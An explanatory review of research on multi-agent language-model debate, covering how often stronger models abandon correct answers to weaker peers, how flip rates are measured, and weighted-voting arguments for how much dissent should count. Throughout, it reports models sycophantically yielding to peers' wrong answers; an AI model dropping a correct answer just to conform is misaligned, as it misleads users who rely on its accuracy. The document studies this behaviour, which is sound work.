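# When stronger language models yield to weaker ones in debate

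## What counts as a stronger model yielding to a weaker one?

Large language models are programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce more of it. Developers sometimes give several of them the same question and let them discuss it, expecting each to catch mistakes the others miss. In some of these discussions, a more capable model drops a correct answer because a less capable one disagrees. This is a problem for using discussion to improve answers, and it also matters for weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker supervisor's labels, judgements or criticism train or correct a stronger model.

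*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) drew problems for mixed groups of models from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions. In one GSM8K problem, a host must find the number of guests at which two party venues cost the same. The first charges a flat $200, and food costs another $5 per guest. The second charges $25 per guest with food included. In a hypothetical debate, a strong model sets 200 + 5n equal to 25n and answers 10. A weak model objects that the $25 already covers food, so the $5 is irrelevant, then divides 200 by 25 and answers 8. The strong model agrees that it counted the food needlessly and switches to 8. The switch is a mistake, since with eight guests the first venue costs $240 and the second $200.

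A model yields when it changes its answer to a peer's after seeing the peer's answer or argument. Yielding is wrongful when the model gives up a correct answer. For example, if the correct answer is 10, a strong model yields wrongfully when it switches from 10 to a weaker model's answer of 8. If the strong model had started with 8 and the weaker one had argued for 10, it would have been right to yield.

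### How a peer debate runs

Such exchanges usually take place in peer debate. Du, Li and colleagues (2023) developed this method in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, mostly using three copies of an early ChatGPT model over two rounds. Each copy first answers alone and explains its reasoning. A script then pastes the other copies' responses into each copy's prompt and asks it to treat them as advice and update its answer. The experimenter can repeat this revision step for any number of rounds. A majority vote usually decides the group's final answer.

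In one of Du and colleagues' worked examples, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy of the model correctly answered 595 gems and the other answered 225. After reading the correct solution, the second copy adopted the right number of rubies but miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. In the next round it agreed on 595. On a hundred GSM8K problems, debate reached 85% accuracy, compared with 77% for a single copy and 81% for a vote among copies that didn't see one another's work. The difference between debate and the vote was within the reported error on GSM8K, but was much larger on arithmetic (82% against 69%). Du and colleagues also described the models as rather "agreeable".

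In judged debate, by contrast, models argue for competing answers, and a judge, often a weaker model, decides between them. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) assigns each debater an answer to defend. The rules may even forbid debaters to concede, as in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), so the risk there is that the judge yields.

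### Stronger on the task, weaker on the question

The stronger model is the one with the higher accuracy when each model answers the task alone. Size and reputation are poor substitutes for this measurement. In *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) tested models separately on the harder problems in a competition mathematics set before mixing them. Google's Gemma-3-12B solved 67.8% and Alibaba's Qwen-7B solved 58.1%, so Gemma is the stronger of that pair. Meta's Llama-70B has ten times as many parameters as Qwen-7B but solved only 44.2%, so it would count as the weaker model in a debate between them on these problems.

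A model that is more accurate on average can still be wrong on a question that a weaker model gets right. Suppose one model is right on 70% of questions and another on 60%. The ten-point gap equals the share of questions that only the first gets right minus the share that only the second gets right, but the two accuracies alone don't determine either share. The shares could be 10% and 0%, in which case the weaker model is never right when the stronger one is wrong. They could also be 40% and 30%, in which case the weaker model is the correct one on three in seven of the questions that exactly one model gets right.

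Nilayam and colleagues found cases where a weaker model helped a stronger one correct its answer. They paired Gemma-3-12B with Qwen-7B on 300 MuSiQue questions, which require chaining several facts together, and on which Qwen was about 11 points less accurate. When a Gemma copy began wrong and Qwen began right, Gemma reached the correct answer after one exchange in 62.5% of cases. When both began wrong, it did so in 4.9%, so Gemma would have missed most of the corrections in the first group if it had never yielded to Qwen.

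Whether a change helps or harms therefore depends on where the answer started and where it ended, which gives four possible transitions.

| First answer | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | The model held a right answer |
| Correct | Incorrect | Wrongful flip |
| Incorrect | Correct | Correction |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | The model kept its error or swapped it for another |

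The last row is easy to overlook. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o saw what other copies had answered. In 960 cases, a copy that had kept its answer when merely asked to reconsider then adopted a peer's answer, and in 316 of those it moved from one wrong answer to another. A raw count of changed answers would include these moves. Wrongful flips also cover slightly more than wrongful yielding, because a model can abandon its answer for one that nobody proposed. Of 2,436 changes after GPT-4o copies saw their peers' answers, 295 ended at an option no peer had chosen.

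The flip rate is the share of initially correct answers that a model abandons after a challenge:

flip rate = P(final answer incorrect | first answer correct)

A model's flip rate is the share of its correct answers that turn wrong after it sees an argument for a wrong option. If it answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and 20 of those 80 turn wrong, its flip rate is 25%. This definition follows *Who Flips?*, in which Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) measured flip rates without a full debate. They instructed a model to write an argument for a wrong option. In a fresh session, the model under test answered the question unaided, and it saw the argument and answered again only if it had been right. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.1 and several sizes of Llama and Qwen.

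Other papers use different names for similar quantities ("harmful revision", "corruption", "vulnerability rate"), and they do not always measure the same part of the conversation. Nilayam and colleagues concentrate on the first exchange, while *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) counts changes from one round to the next. Two models' flip rates also cover different sets of questions, because each rate includes only the questions that the model first answered correctly. In Nikeghbal and colleagues' experiment, 59% of questions qualified for Llama-3.1-8B and 89% for GPT-5.1.

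### What a flip rate leaves open

Models change their answers even when nobody disagrees with them. Hao and colleagues ran five copies of GPT-4o on multiple-choice exam questions and kept the 1,040 questions on which the copies' first answers differed. They then asked each copy to reconsider its first answer under three separate conditions: with no further information, with the other copies' answers, and with the other copies' answers and reasoning. The copies changed 37.0% of their answers in the first condition, 46.9% in the second and 50.6% in the third. Seeing the other copies' answers and reasoning therefore added only about 14 points, though without the first condition all the changes could have been attributed to the peers. The 37.0% is high partly because the study kept only the questions on which GPT-4o was least settled.

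The remedy is a control run with no peers and the same prompt wording as the debate. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when Hao and colleagues neutrally asked it to answer again, and 16.7% when they told it to reconsider. On the exam questions, the rate without peers was 11.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74.1% for Qwen3-Plus, so each model needs its own control run.

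A debating model has much more text to read than a model in a no-peer run. To control for this, Bertalanič and Fortuna gave some models their peers' reasoning about entirely different problems. They tested teams of ten copies of Ministral-3-8B, a small model from Mistral, on a hundred difficult arithmetic problems. Accuracy was 48.3% when each copy revised alone, 31.3% with the unrelated reasoning and 20.7% in real debate, so more than half of the drop occurred without any disagreement about the question. The pattern does not hold for every model, and unrelated text slightly helped Qwen2.5-7B. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) uses a similar control, comparing how strongly a model endorses its earlier position after filler messages and after a real argument. Its committees of models discussed opinion questions with no right answer, and members kept their initial option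 over a whole debate in 92.2–96.6% of comparisons, so exposure to peers does not always change positions much.

Group accuracy also does not show which model changed its answer. Du and colleagues paired ChatGPT with Google's Bard on 20 maths problems. Alone, Bard solved 11 and ChatGPT 14; together they solved 17. ChatGPT may have kept all 14 and gained three, or lost two and gained five, and the total would still be 17. Hao and colleagues counted changes in both directions for their group vote. Compared with plain reconsideration, reading peers' reasoning turned 107 group answers from wrong to right and 107 from right to wrong, leaving accuracy unchanged.

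The arithmetic behind such cancellations is simple. Let A be a model's accuracy before the discussion, f its flip rate and c the share of its wrong answers that it corrects. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × c − A × f

A strong model starts with more correct answers than wrong ones, so directly comparing the rates at which it abandons correct answers and fixes wrong ones can mislead. If it starts at 90% accuracy and abandons only 5% of its correct answers, it must fix 45% of its wrong ones to break even. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's debates on hard exam questions, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 12.9% of its correct answers and fixed 18.9% of its wrong ones, which they describe as a net-constructive pattern. But at its solo accuracy of 57.3%, those rates amount to about seven answers lost and eight gained per hundred questions, so the losses and gains nearly cancel out.

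A group can also fall short of its best member without that member changing its answer. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams underperformed by 6.3–41.1% even when the experimenters told them who the expert was, and attributes the shortfall to compromise between the members' views. In a vote, two weak models can outnumber a strong one that never changes its answer. To distinguish these cases from yielding, a study can record each model's answer in every round, sort the answers into the four transitions, and keep that record separate from the vote.

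The number of agents on each side also affects individual answers. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) groups agents by their starting position in logic problems. Agents that began in a correct majority were right at the end more than 97% of the time. Against a wrong consensus, Gemini 2.5 Flash recovered the right answer in 34.4% of cases and GPT-5-mini in 30.0%. A strong model that yields to two weak ones may be responding to how many there are, so a fair comparison keeps the number of opposing agents fixed. Nilayam and colleagues do something close to this by comparing each mixed panel, in which one of the three models is different, with a panel of three identical models. The difference between the panels estimates the effect of the different peer beyond that of self-revision and discussion among identical models.

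Finally, a low flip rate may only mean that a model rarely changes its answers, even when they are wrong. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) showed small open models the answers of six simulated peers and measured how often the models abandoned correct answers and how often they corrected wrong ones. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, Gemma-2-9B abandoned 18.4% of its correct answers and Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 95.5%. When all six peers were right, Gemma corrected only 5.0% of its wrong answers, while Qwen corrected 98.2%. Gemma usually kept its answer whether the peers were right or wrong, and Qwen usually followed them, so Gemma's lower flip rate alone doesn't show that it was more robust.

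The necessary control is therefore the correction rate, measured in trials where the model starts wrong and a peer is right. Nikeghbal and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol omits these trials. Even with both rates, the comparison is imperfect, as Qu and colleagues point out, because the questions a model initially misses are probably harder than the ones it gets right. Their simulated peers also had no solo accuracy, so the experiment measures susceptibility to peers in general. To show that a model yields to a *weaker* one, experimenters need a real opponent whose ability they have measured on the same task.

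### Three proposed causes

In the party example, the strong model had the right answer and the means to confirm it. One proposed cause of its switch is deference learned in training. A base model is trained only to predict text. Further training to follow instructions and satisfy raters turns it into an instruction-tuned model, and this may encourage sycophancy, a tendency to agree with another party at the expense of accuracy. A second proposed cause is persuasive argument, since the objection about the food sounds as if it came from someone who had read the question more carefully. A third is weak self-verification, which means checking one's own answer poorly when working without outside help. Here, the check would have been to put 10 and 8 back into the two prices and see which number made them equal.

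## How often do stronger models lose correct answers in mixed debates?

Researchers began to measure this in 2023. In *Examining Inter-Consistency of Large Language Models Collaboration*, Xiong, Ding and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, debate ChatGPT, and ChatGPT debate LLaMA-13B, an early open model from Meta. The two-option questions came from e-CARE, which covers causes and effects, and PIQA, which covers how everyday objects behave. Each model first chose an option and gave a short reason. If the two disagreed, they took turns rebutting or conceding for up to six rounds. If they reached agreement, the option they agreed on became the pair's answer. Otherwise, all their arguments counted equally towards the pair's answer.

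GPT-4 lost little by debating ChatGPT. On its own, it scored 86.0% on e-CARE and 95.2% on PIQA, and the pair scored 86.0% and 92.7%. ChatGPT lost more by debating LLaMA. On its own, it scored 81.5% on e-CARE and 80.7% on PIQA, and the pair scored 74.9% and 75.8%.

Xiong and colleagues also recorded which model conceded. GPT-4 conceded 7.6% of its disputes with ChatGPT on e-CARE and 10.6% on PIQA, while ChatGPT conceded 39.9% and 32.1% of its disputes with LLaMA. The gap in ability doesn't explain the difference, because on e-CARE ChatGPT was almost 15 points more accurate than LLaMA, while GPT-4 was only about 4 points more accurate than ChatGPT. Xiong and colleagues attribute ChatGPT's concessions to LLaMA's poor debating. LLaMA mostly repeated that its own option was more plausible, without engaging with ChatGPT's reasons, and ChatGPT wavered.

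Some of those concessions were sensible, and we can roughly estimate how many from the accuracy figures. Each question has two options, so when the models disagree, exactly one is right. On e-CARE, only ChatGPT was right on 23.7% of the questions and only LLaMA on 9.2%, so they disagreed on 32.9%. ChatGPT conceded 39.9% of these disputes, or about 13 per hundred questions, and the pair scored 6.7 points below ChatGPT alone. If every dispute ended with one side conceding, ChatGPT would have given up about 10 correct answers per hundred questions, or 12% of all its correct answers, and corrected about 3 wrong ones. It would have yielded in 42% of the disputes in which it was right and 35% of those in which it was wrong, so its concessions did not separate LLaMA's right answers from its wrong ones. The assumption is not exact. On PIQA, GPT-4 conceded on 1.9 per hundred questions while the pair's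 accuracy fell by 2.5 points, so some disputes must have ended in another way.

Adding a second weaker partner lowered accuracy further on PIQA. When GPT-4 debated both ChatGPT and Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, the group scored 86.0%, 9 points below GPT-4 alone. On e-CARE, the loss was only about 1 point. Either loss could occur even if GPT-4 conceded no more often than it did with one weaker partner.

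### What the vote loses and what the discussion loses

Wynn and colleagues took a majority vote before and after the models read one another's answers, to separate losses due to outvoting from losses due to discussion. They formed groups of three from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral's Mistral-7B, all small models from 2023 and 2024. They tested the groups on GSM8K, the source of the party-venue problem; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects; and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. They sampled 100 questions from each set, ran each debate for two rounds after the first answers, and averaged the results over five random seeds.

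GPT-4o-mini was the strongest model on all three benchmarks. Alone, Llama scored 57.0% on CommonSenseQA, 55.6% on MMLU and 76.4% on GSM8K, and Mistral scored 41.6%, 34.0% and 34.2%. The table gives the group's vote before and after discussion, in per cent.

| Group | CommonSenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone, for comparison | 74.8 | 82.6 | 93.2 |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Mistrals | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
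| Two GPT-4o-minis, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Llamas | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| Two GPT-4o-minis, one Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |
| Two Llamas, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| One Llama, two Mistrals | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
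| Three Llamas | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Three Mistrals | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |

On MMLU, a debate group of one GPT-4o-mini and two Mistrals scored 23.8 points lower than GPT-4o-mini alone. Most of that gap existed before the models read each other's answers, because the two Mistrals could outvote the stronger model, and the first vote scored only 65.8%. Discussion then lowered accuracy by another 7.0 points.

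With two Llamas on GSM8K, the vote's accuracy rose from 88.4% to 92.8% after discussion. That is about what GPT-4o-mini scores alone, so the debate offered no advantage over asking the strongest model. The result may differ from Mistral's on MMLU because Llama solves three-quarters of the GSM8K problems alone and can follow a correct solution when GPT-4o-mini presents one. Mistral scores 34% on MMLU, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

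With only 100 questions per run, some of these movements may be noise. Wynn and colleagues report standard errors, which estimate how far each average would typically move if they ran the experiment again. For the group with two Mistrals on MMLU, the errors are 2.9 points before the discussion and 1.2 after it. If the two votes were independent, the error on their difference would be

√(2.9² + 1.2²) ≈ 3.1 points,

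so the 7.0-point drop is 2.2 times its error. The 4.4-point gain with two Llamas on GSM8K is 2.1 times its error. The loss and the gain therefore have about equal support, and with five seeds neither is conclusive. The true errors may be somewhat smaller, because both votes in each comparison cover the same questions.

The evidence is weaker for groups in which GPT-4o-mini held the majority. With two GPT-4o-minis, the vote fell in five of six comparisons, by 0.4 to 2.2 points, but each fall was smaller than its error. Wynn and colleagues write that debate can reduce accuracy even when the stronger models outnumber the weaker ones. The results for two Llamas and one Mistral support that claim better, since their vote on MMLU fell by 8.2 points, or 2.8 times the error. Three Llamas lost 3.8 points on the same set, so replacing one of them with a weaker model roughly doubled the loss. The clearest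 fall was for one Llama with two Mistrals, which dropped 12 points on MMLU, five times the error, and ended at half of Llama's solo score.

On CommonSenseQA, the accuracy of the group's vote fell after debate in all ten groups that Wynn and colleagues tried, including a group of three GPT-4o-minis. Several of the drops, including the one for a GPT-4o-mini with two Llamas, are within the margin of error, so the results are more convincing together than individually.

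A group's vote can also become less accurate because the weaker models change their answers. Three Mistrals debating without a stronger model lost 9.2 points on MMLU. In a mixed group, a Mistral that first agreed with GPT-4o-mini's correct answer could switch to the other Mistral's wrong one, making the majority wrong.

The same ambiguity affects a much larger experiment in *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), in which small models marked other models' solutions as correct or incorrect, with the reference answer in the prompt. These models are called judges, but in the debates three of them discuss a single verdict as peers. Each model gives a verdict, then criticises the others' verdicts and refines its own for up to five rounds. The debate stops when all three agree, and if they still disagree after the last round, the majority verdict stands.

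Alibaba's Qwen3-4B gave the right verdict 87.81% of the time when it worked alone. In a debate with Qwen3-1.7B (85.96% alone) and Qwen2.5-3B (76.89% alone), the group scored 84.52%, less than either of its two better members alone. Laddha and colleagues collected 64,824 verdicts for each arrangement, so the drop of more than 3 points from Qwen3-4B's score is far too large to be chance. The weaker partners seem to matter, since three copies of Qwen3-4B, run at different levels of randomness, scored 87.04% under the same procedure, less than a point below Qwen3-4B alone.

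Laddha and colleagues attribute the larger loss to weaker models corrupting the stronger one's verdicts. They may be right, but without a vote from before the debate, the two weaker models could just as well have outvoted Qwen3-4B from the start. Their count of changed verdicts comes from the debate among three copies of Qwen3-4B. When those copies initially disagreed, a correct copy gave up its verdict in 35–40% of cases. That rate is high for a task in which the model can compare the solution with the reference answer, but it measures how often a model yields to its equals, not to weaker models.

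### When the stronger model itself switches

To find out whether GPT-4o-mini changed its own answers, Wynn and colleagues sorted the revisions into the four transitions. Most answers that began wrong stayed wrong, and more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. But these counts pool all the models in a group, so they don't show which model changed its answers.

Wynn and colleagues provide more direct evidence in plots that show how often each of the three models abandoned a correct answer, depending on how many peers had agreed with it. The models flipped most when no peer shared their answer and less often as more peers did. The pattern varied with the task. On GSM8K, GPT-4o-mini and Mistral were both much less likely to abandon a correct answer than Llama, so the tendency to flip did not simply rise or fall with ability. The plots are good evidence that the strongest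 model was most likely to flip when no peer agreed with it, but the text does not state its exact flip rate.

When GPT-4o-mini is the only member of its group with the right answer, the two other models' errors also suggest that the question is difficult, and GPT-4o-mini may have been unsure too. Some of the extra flips could therefore reflect doubt from before the discussion. Wynn and colleagues ran no control in which the models reconsidered alone, so they can't separate this earlier doubt from the effect of the discussion.

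The balance between harmful and helpful changes also varies between studies. Wynn and colleagues saw net harm in their groups of smaller models, but Hao and colleagues found none in debates between copies of a single model. They tested eight combinations of model and question set, covering GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus, and in all eight found at least as many changes from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The difference was statistically clear only for GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

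Wynn and colleagues then tried to reduce the flips with an incentive. Political scientists have found that people's factual answers show less partisan bias when correct answers earn them money. Similarly, Wynn and colleagues told each model that it would receive a payoff of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and that its goal was to maximise its total. If the models had been switching only to agree with their peers, this might have stopped them. The incentive did not significantly reduce the number of correct answers that turned wrong, regardless of how many peers agreed with the model, and in many cases the number went up.

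This failure has at least two possible explanations. The models' tendency to agree may be too strong for one sentence about payoffs to overcome. Or the models may have switched because the peer's answer looked more likely to be correct, in which case switching would maximise their expected payoff. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so it is stronger evidence against the payoff prompt as a remedy than for or against deference as a cause.

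A model can also lose many correct answers without a weaker partner. On the difficult arithmetic problems where Ministral-3-8B did so badly in debate, Bertalanič and Fortuna found that it abandoned 70.0% of its correct answers after reading responses from copies of itself. It is therefore more useful to compare a mixed group with a same-model group.

*Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost* (2026) compares pairs of stronger models, pairs of weaker models and mixed pairs on maths problems. After the first exchange, pairs of stronger models had changed their answers least and pairs of weaker models most, with mixed pairs in between. This fits the finding of Xiong and colleagues that the stronger model usually keeps its answer. But mixed pairs would also fall in between if each model changed its answer as often as it does with a copy of itself, because the pair's rate would be the average of a low rate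 and a high one. The result is therefore no evidence that the stronger model changes its answer more often when its partner is weak. Studies that pair different models and track each one separately give better estimates, and they also show what kind of argument leads the stronger model to give up a correct answer.

### Two against one

A strong model in a group of three often faces two weaker ones that agree with each other. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) tested this situation with logic puzzles in which every character is a knight, who always tells the truth, a knave, who always lies, or a spy, who may do either. The models had to work out each character's role from the characters' statements. They first assigned a role to every character, then discussed the characters one at a time and could revise each role after hearing the arguments. Most of the teams mixed stronger and weaker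 models of 2025, such as GPT-5-nano with Qwen-Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

Models that started in a correct minority kept their answer more often than models that started in an incorrect minority changed theirs. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* interprets this as a bias towards their own starting answers. Such a bias preserves wrong answers as well as correct ones, but it favours the stronger model, which starts out right more often. Models were less likely to correct a wrong answer when most of their team shared it, especially if they were weak. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite started in an incorrect majority, it reached the right answer in only 3.6% of cases in one of the teams, compared with about a third for the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash.

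The study also used a regression over 745 observations to estimate which features of a debate predicted its outcome. With the team's initial accuracy, the puzzle's size and several other factors held constant, whether the strong model began in the minority had no detectable effect on final accuracy (coefficient 0.011, standard error 0.012). Teams did agree less over the course of the debate when the strong model began in the minority (coefficient −0.102, standard error 0.010). These results are not what one would expect if the strong model routinely gave in on these puzzles.

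Debate also raised the share of correct solutions by individual models, from 35.3% to 77.1% on puzzles with four characters and from 22.7% to 44.9% on puzzles with eight. These gains are relative to the models' first proposals, and part of them may come from going through the puzzle again one character at a time, which a model could do without peers. Even so, the results differ greatly from those of Wynn and colleagues on MMLU. The stronger members here were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The puzzles may also suit discussion, because a model can test a claim about one character against all the other statements, whereas a model that doesn't know a fact of history or law has little to test a peer's claim against.

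A wrong majority answer can spread even when all the models are equally strong. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) ran debates among three copies of the same small open model, using Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B in turn. In the control, the copies reconsidered the same questions for as many rounds without seeing one another's answers. On questions with a known answer and a fixed list of options, debate was more accurate than a vote on the first answers, by about one percentage point for two of the models and less for the third. But unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common after debate than in the control.

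When a group splits two to one, a user can see from the dissenting answer that the question is in doubt. If the dissenter is a stronger model that had the right answer and yields, the result of the vote and the group's measured accuracy stay the same, but the sign of doubt disappears. The unanimous answer can then mislead anyone who treats agreement as evidence. Accuracy after a vote misses this harm whenever the stronger model was already going to lose the vote.

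### More rounds

Each additional round of debate gives a model another chance to abandon a correct answer. In Wynn and colleagues' experiments, changes from right to wrong outnumbered changes from wrong to right in both the first and second rounds. Models that had resisted changing correct answers in the first round also resisted less in the second. As a result, many groups' accuracy kept falling as the debate continued, most clearly on MMLU and CommonSenseQA.

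The logic puzzles did not show this decline. When the teams discussed every character twice instead of once, the effect on final accuracy was small and statistically insignificant (a coefficient of 0.019 with an error of 0.015). The two findings don't strictly conflict, though, because two rounds of general discussion are a different treatment from two passes through a structured puzzle.

Batra and colleagues had three copies of a model debate 600 questions for twelve rounds. Copies that disagreed at first converged quickly and then tended to stay in agreement. Batra and colleagues used the correlation between the copies' errors to calculate how many independent voters the three were equivalent to. This number approached one in long debates, while copies that reconsidered separately kept much more of their independence. If mixed groups behave the same way, most changes of answer happen early,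 and later rounds are unlikely to help a stronger model recover an answer it has dropped, because no other model is still arguing for it.

### Committees of 2026 models

Most of these experiments used small models or models that newer ones have since replaced. The September 2026 paper *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* is an exception. It tested three sets of committees. The first set used three copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the second used three versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna, Terra and Sol), and the third combined Terra with Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling. When two members debated, they switched to a different option in 4.1% of turns in the first set, 5.2% in the second and 4.8% in the third.

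These rates are far below the 32–40% of disputes that ChatGPT conceded to LLaMA in 2023, but the two measurements have little in common. The 2026 committees discussed 50 opinion questions, such as whether a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. Those questions have no correct answers, so a switch can't be a wrongful flip or a correction, and no member counts as stronger.

The denominators also differ. Xiong and colleagues counted only the questions on which two models disagreed, while the 2026 figure covers all sampled turns, most of which involved little disagreement. In turns without an instruction to be friendly or hostile, members reported strong agreement with the message they were answering in 64.7–92.4% of replies, depending on the committee. When a member met moderate disagreement and then declared strong agreement with it, the member switched options every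 time in the two all-GPT sets and 55% of the time in the mixed set, though each of these rates is based on no more than 20 turns.

A further experiment in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* comes closer to testing whether models yield. In 300 cases from the mixed committees, one member was privately told to oppose the other's central conclusion. The other member changed its option in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% when the same debates continued without the instruction. The opposition did change what members wrote. Three-quarters of the replies to it expressed moderate disagreement, compared with a quarter in the ordinary debates. These newer models therefore usually kept their positions under direct challenge, at least on matters of opinion. They might behave differently on a hard factual question, where a peer's objection could reveal a real mistake.

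None of the studies described here has frontier reasoning models from late 2026, with measurably different abilities, debate questions with known answers. The closest is the puzzle study, whose strongest models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smaller GPT-5 models from 2025.

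## How much weight should a weaker model's view get, and how much does it get?

A weaker model's disagreement is evidence that the stronger model may be wrong, and a simple calculation shows how much that evidence should count. Suppose a strong model answers 90% of four-option questions correctly and each of several weak models answers 60% correctly. Suppose also that the models' answers are independent of one another given the correct option, and that a model that errs is equally likely to choose any of the three wrong options. The strong model then picks each wrong option with probability 0.1/3, or about 3.3%, and a weak model does so with probability 0.4/3, or about 13.3%.

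Now the strong model answers A and one weak model answers B. Before anyone answers, all four options are equally likely to be correct, so we can compare how probable this pair of answers would be in each case:

- A is correct: 0.9 × 0.133 = 0.120
- B is correct: 0.033 × 0.6 = 0.020
- C or D is correct: 2 × 0.033 × 0.133 = 0.009

The three numbers add up to 0.149, and 0.120 is 81% of that. The strong model's chance of being right has fallen from 90% to 81%, but its answer is still six times as likely as the weak model's. The table extends the calculation to more dissenters.

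| Weak models' answers | A is correct | B is correct | C or D is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One says B | 80.6% | 13.4% | 6.0% |
| One says B, another says C | 73.0% | 12.2% | 14.9% |
| Two say B | 54.8% | 41.1% | 4.1% |
| Three say B | 22.5% | 75.9% | 1.7% |

The strong model should therefore keep its answer against one or two weak dissenters and yield to three who agree with each other. Two dissenters who give different answers are much weaker evidence than two who give the same one, because models that err independently seldom choose the same wrong option.

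### Voting weights

The calculation reduces to a weighted vote. A model with accuracy p picks the correct option with probability p and any particular wrong one with probability (1 − p)/3. Its answer therefore multiplies the odds in favour of its option by 3p/(1 − p), which is 27 for the strong model and 4.5 for a weak one. The odds of A over B are 27/4.5 = 6 with one dissenter, 27/4.5² = 1.3 with two and 27/4.5³ = 0.3 with three. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition and gives each model a voting weight:

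weight = ln(3p/(1 − p))

The strong model's weight is 3.30 and each weak model's is 1.50. Two weak models have a combined weight of 3.01, slightly less than the strong model's, and three have 4.51.

In *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), the economists Nitzan and Paroush studied how to weight votes in groups whose members share a goal but differ in ability, such as a firm's department heads. According to *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013), they showed that the best rule for choosing between two options weights each vote by ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the member's probability of being right, provided that members err independently and the group knows each member's accuracy. Ben-Yashar and Paroush extended the result to more than two options in 2001, according to *Collective decision efficiency and optimal voting mechanisms* (2015).

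The same weights have since appeared in work on language models. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives them for two options. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) derives them for any number of options K, with K − 1 in place of the 3. Ai and colleagues also prove that, if errors are independent, no other rule using the same answers and accuracies does better on average.

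Sometimes the best rule is to copy the best member. Nitzan and Paroush's *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* sets out when a group should follow its expert, take a simple majority vote or use a rule in between. In Ai and colleagues' version, the group gains nothing over its best member if that member's weight is at least as large as all the others' combined. In the example, the strong model's weight is 3.30 and two weak models' combined weight is 3.01, so no rule for combining the three answers can beat the strong model's 90% accuracy. A plain majority vote, with three-way ties broken at random, is only 83.5% accurate.

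Adding a third weak model makes the weak models worth consulting, but the gain is small. The best rule is then to follow the strong model unless all three weak models agree on a different answer. Per hundred questions, this corrects about 2.2 of the strong model's errors and spoils about 0.6 of its correct answers, so accuracy rises to 91.5%. A discussion could do much better than that only if the models' reasoning carried information that their answers alone do not.

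The number of options also matters. With the same accuracies of 90% and 60%, six agreeing weak models are needed to outweigh the strong one on two-option questions, three on four-option questions and two on ten-option questions. More options leave more ways to be wrong, so agreement is less likely to be a coincidence.

The strong model's 90% is also an average, and it may have good reason to be less sure of a particular answer. If its chance of being right on a question is below 60%, a single dissenting weak model with 60% accuracy justifies switching. If two such models agree on the same alternative, the threshold is 87%. Yielding to two weaker peers may therefore be reasonable if the strong model was already unsure. These thresholds are somewhat too high, though, because questions that are hard for the strong model are probably hard for the weak models too.

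### When three peers deserve one vote

The case for yielding to three weak models depends on their independence. If the three are copies that always give the same answer, the second and third add no information. The three should then count as one vote, and the probability that the strong model's answer is right is 81%, rather than the 22.5% it would be if they were independent.

Even slight dependence between the three copies changes the result. Suppose they behave as a single model on one question in ten, all giving the same answer, and err independently on the rest. When all three say B, the strong model's answer is right with probability 59%. If they behave as a single model on half the questions, the probability is 77%. This happens because three independent weak models seldom make the same mistake, so even occasional shared mistakes account for much of their wrong agreement.

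Different models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with one-third if they had chosen at random. Two related Llama models did so 97% of the time. The overlap was greater among more accurate models, even after accounting for whether they came from the same company.

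In the example, two weak models that are both wrong choose the same option a third of the time. If that rose to 60%, the probability that the strong model is right when both weak models agree on a different answer would rise from 55% to 67%. Shared training can cause this overlap, but so can a question with one plausible wrong option that many models choose.

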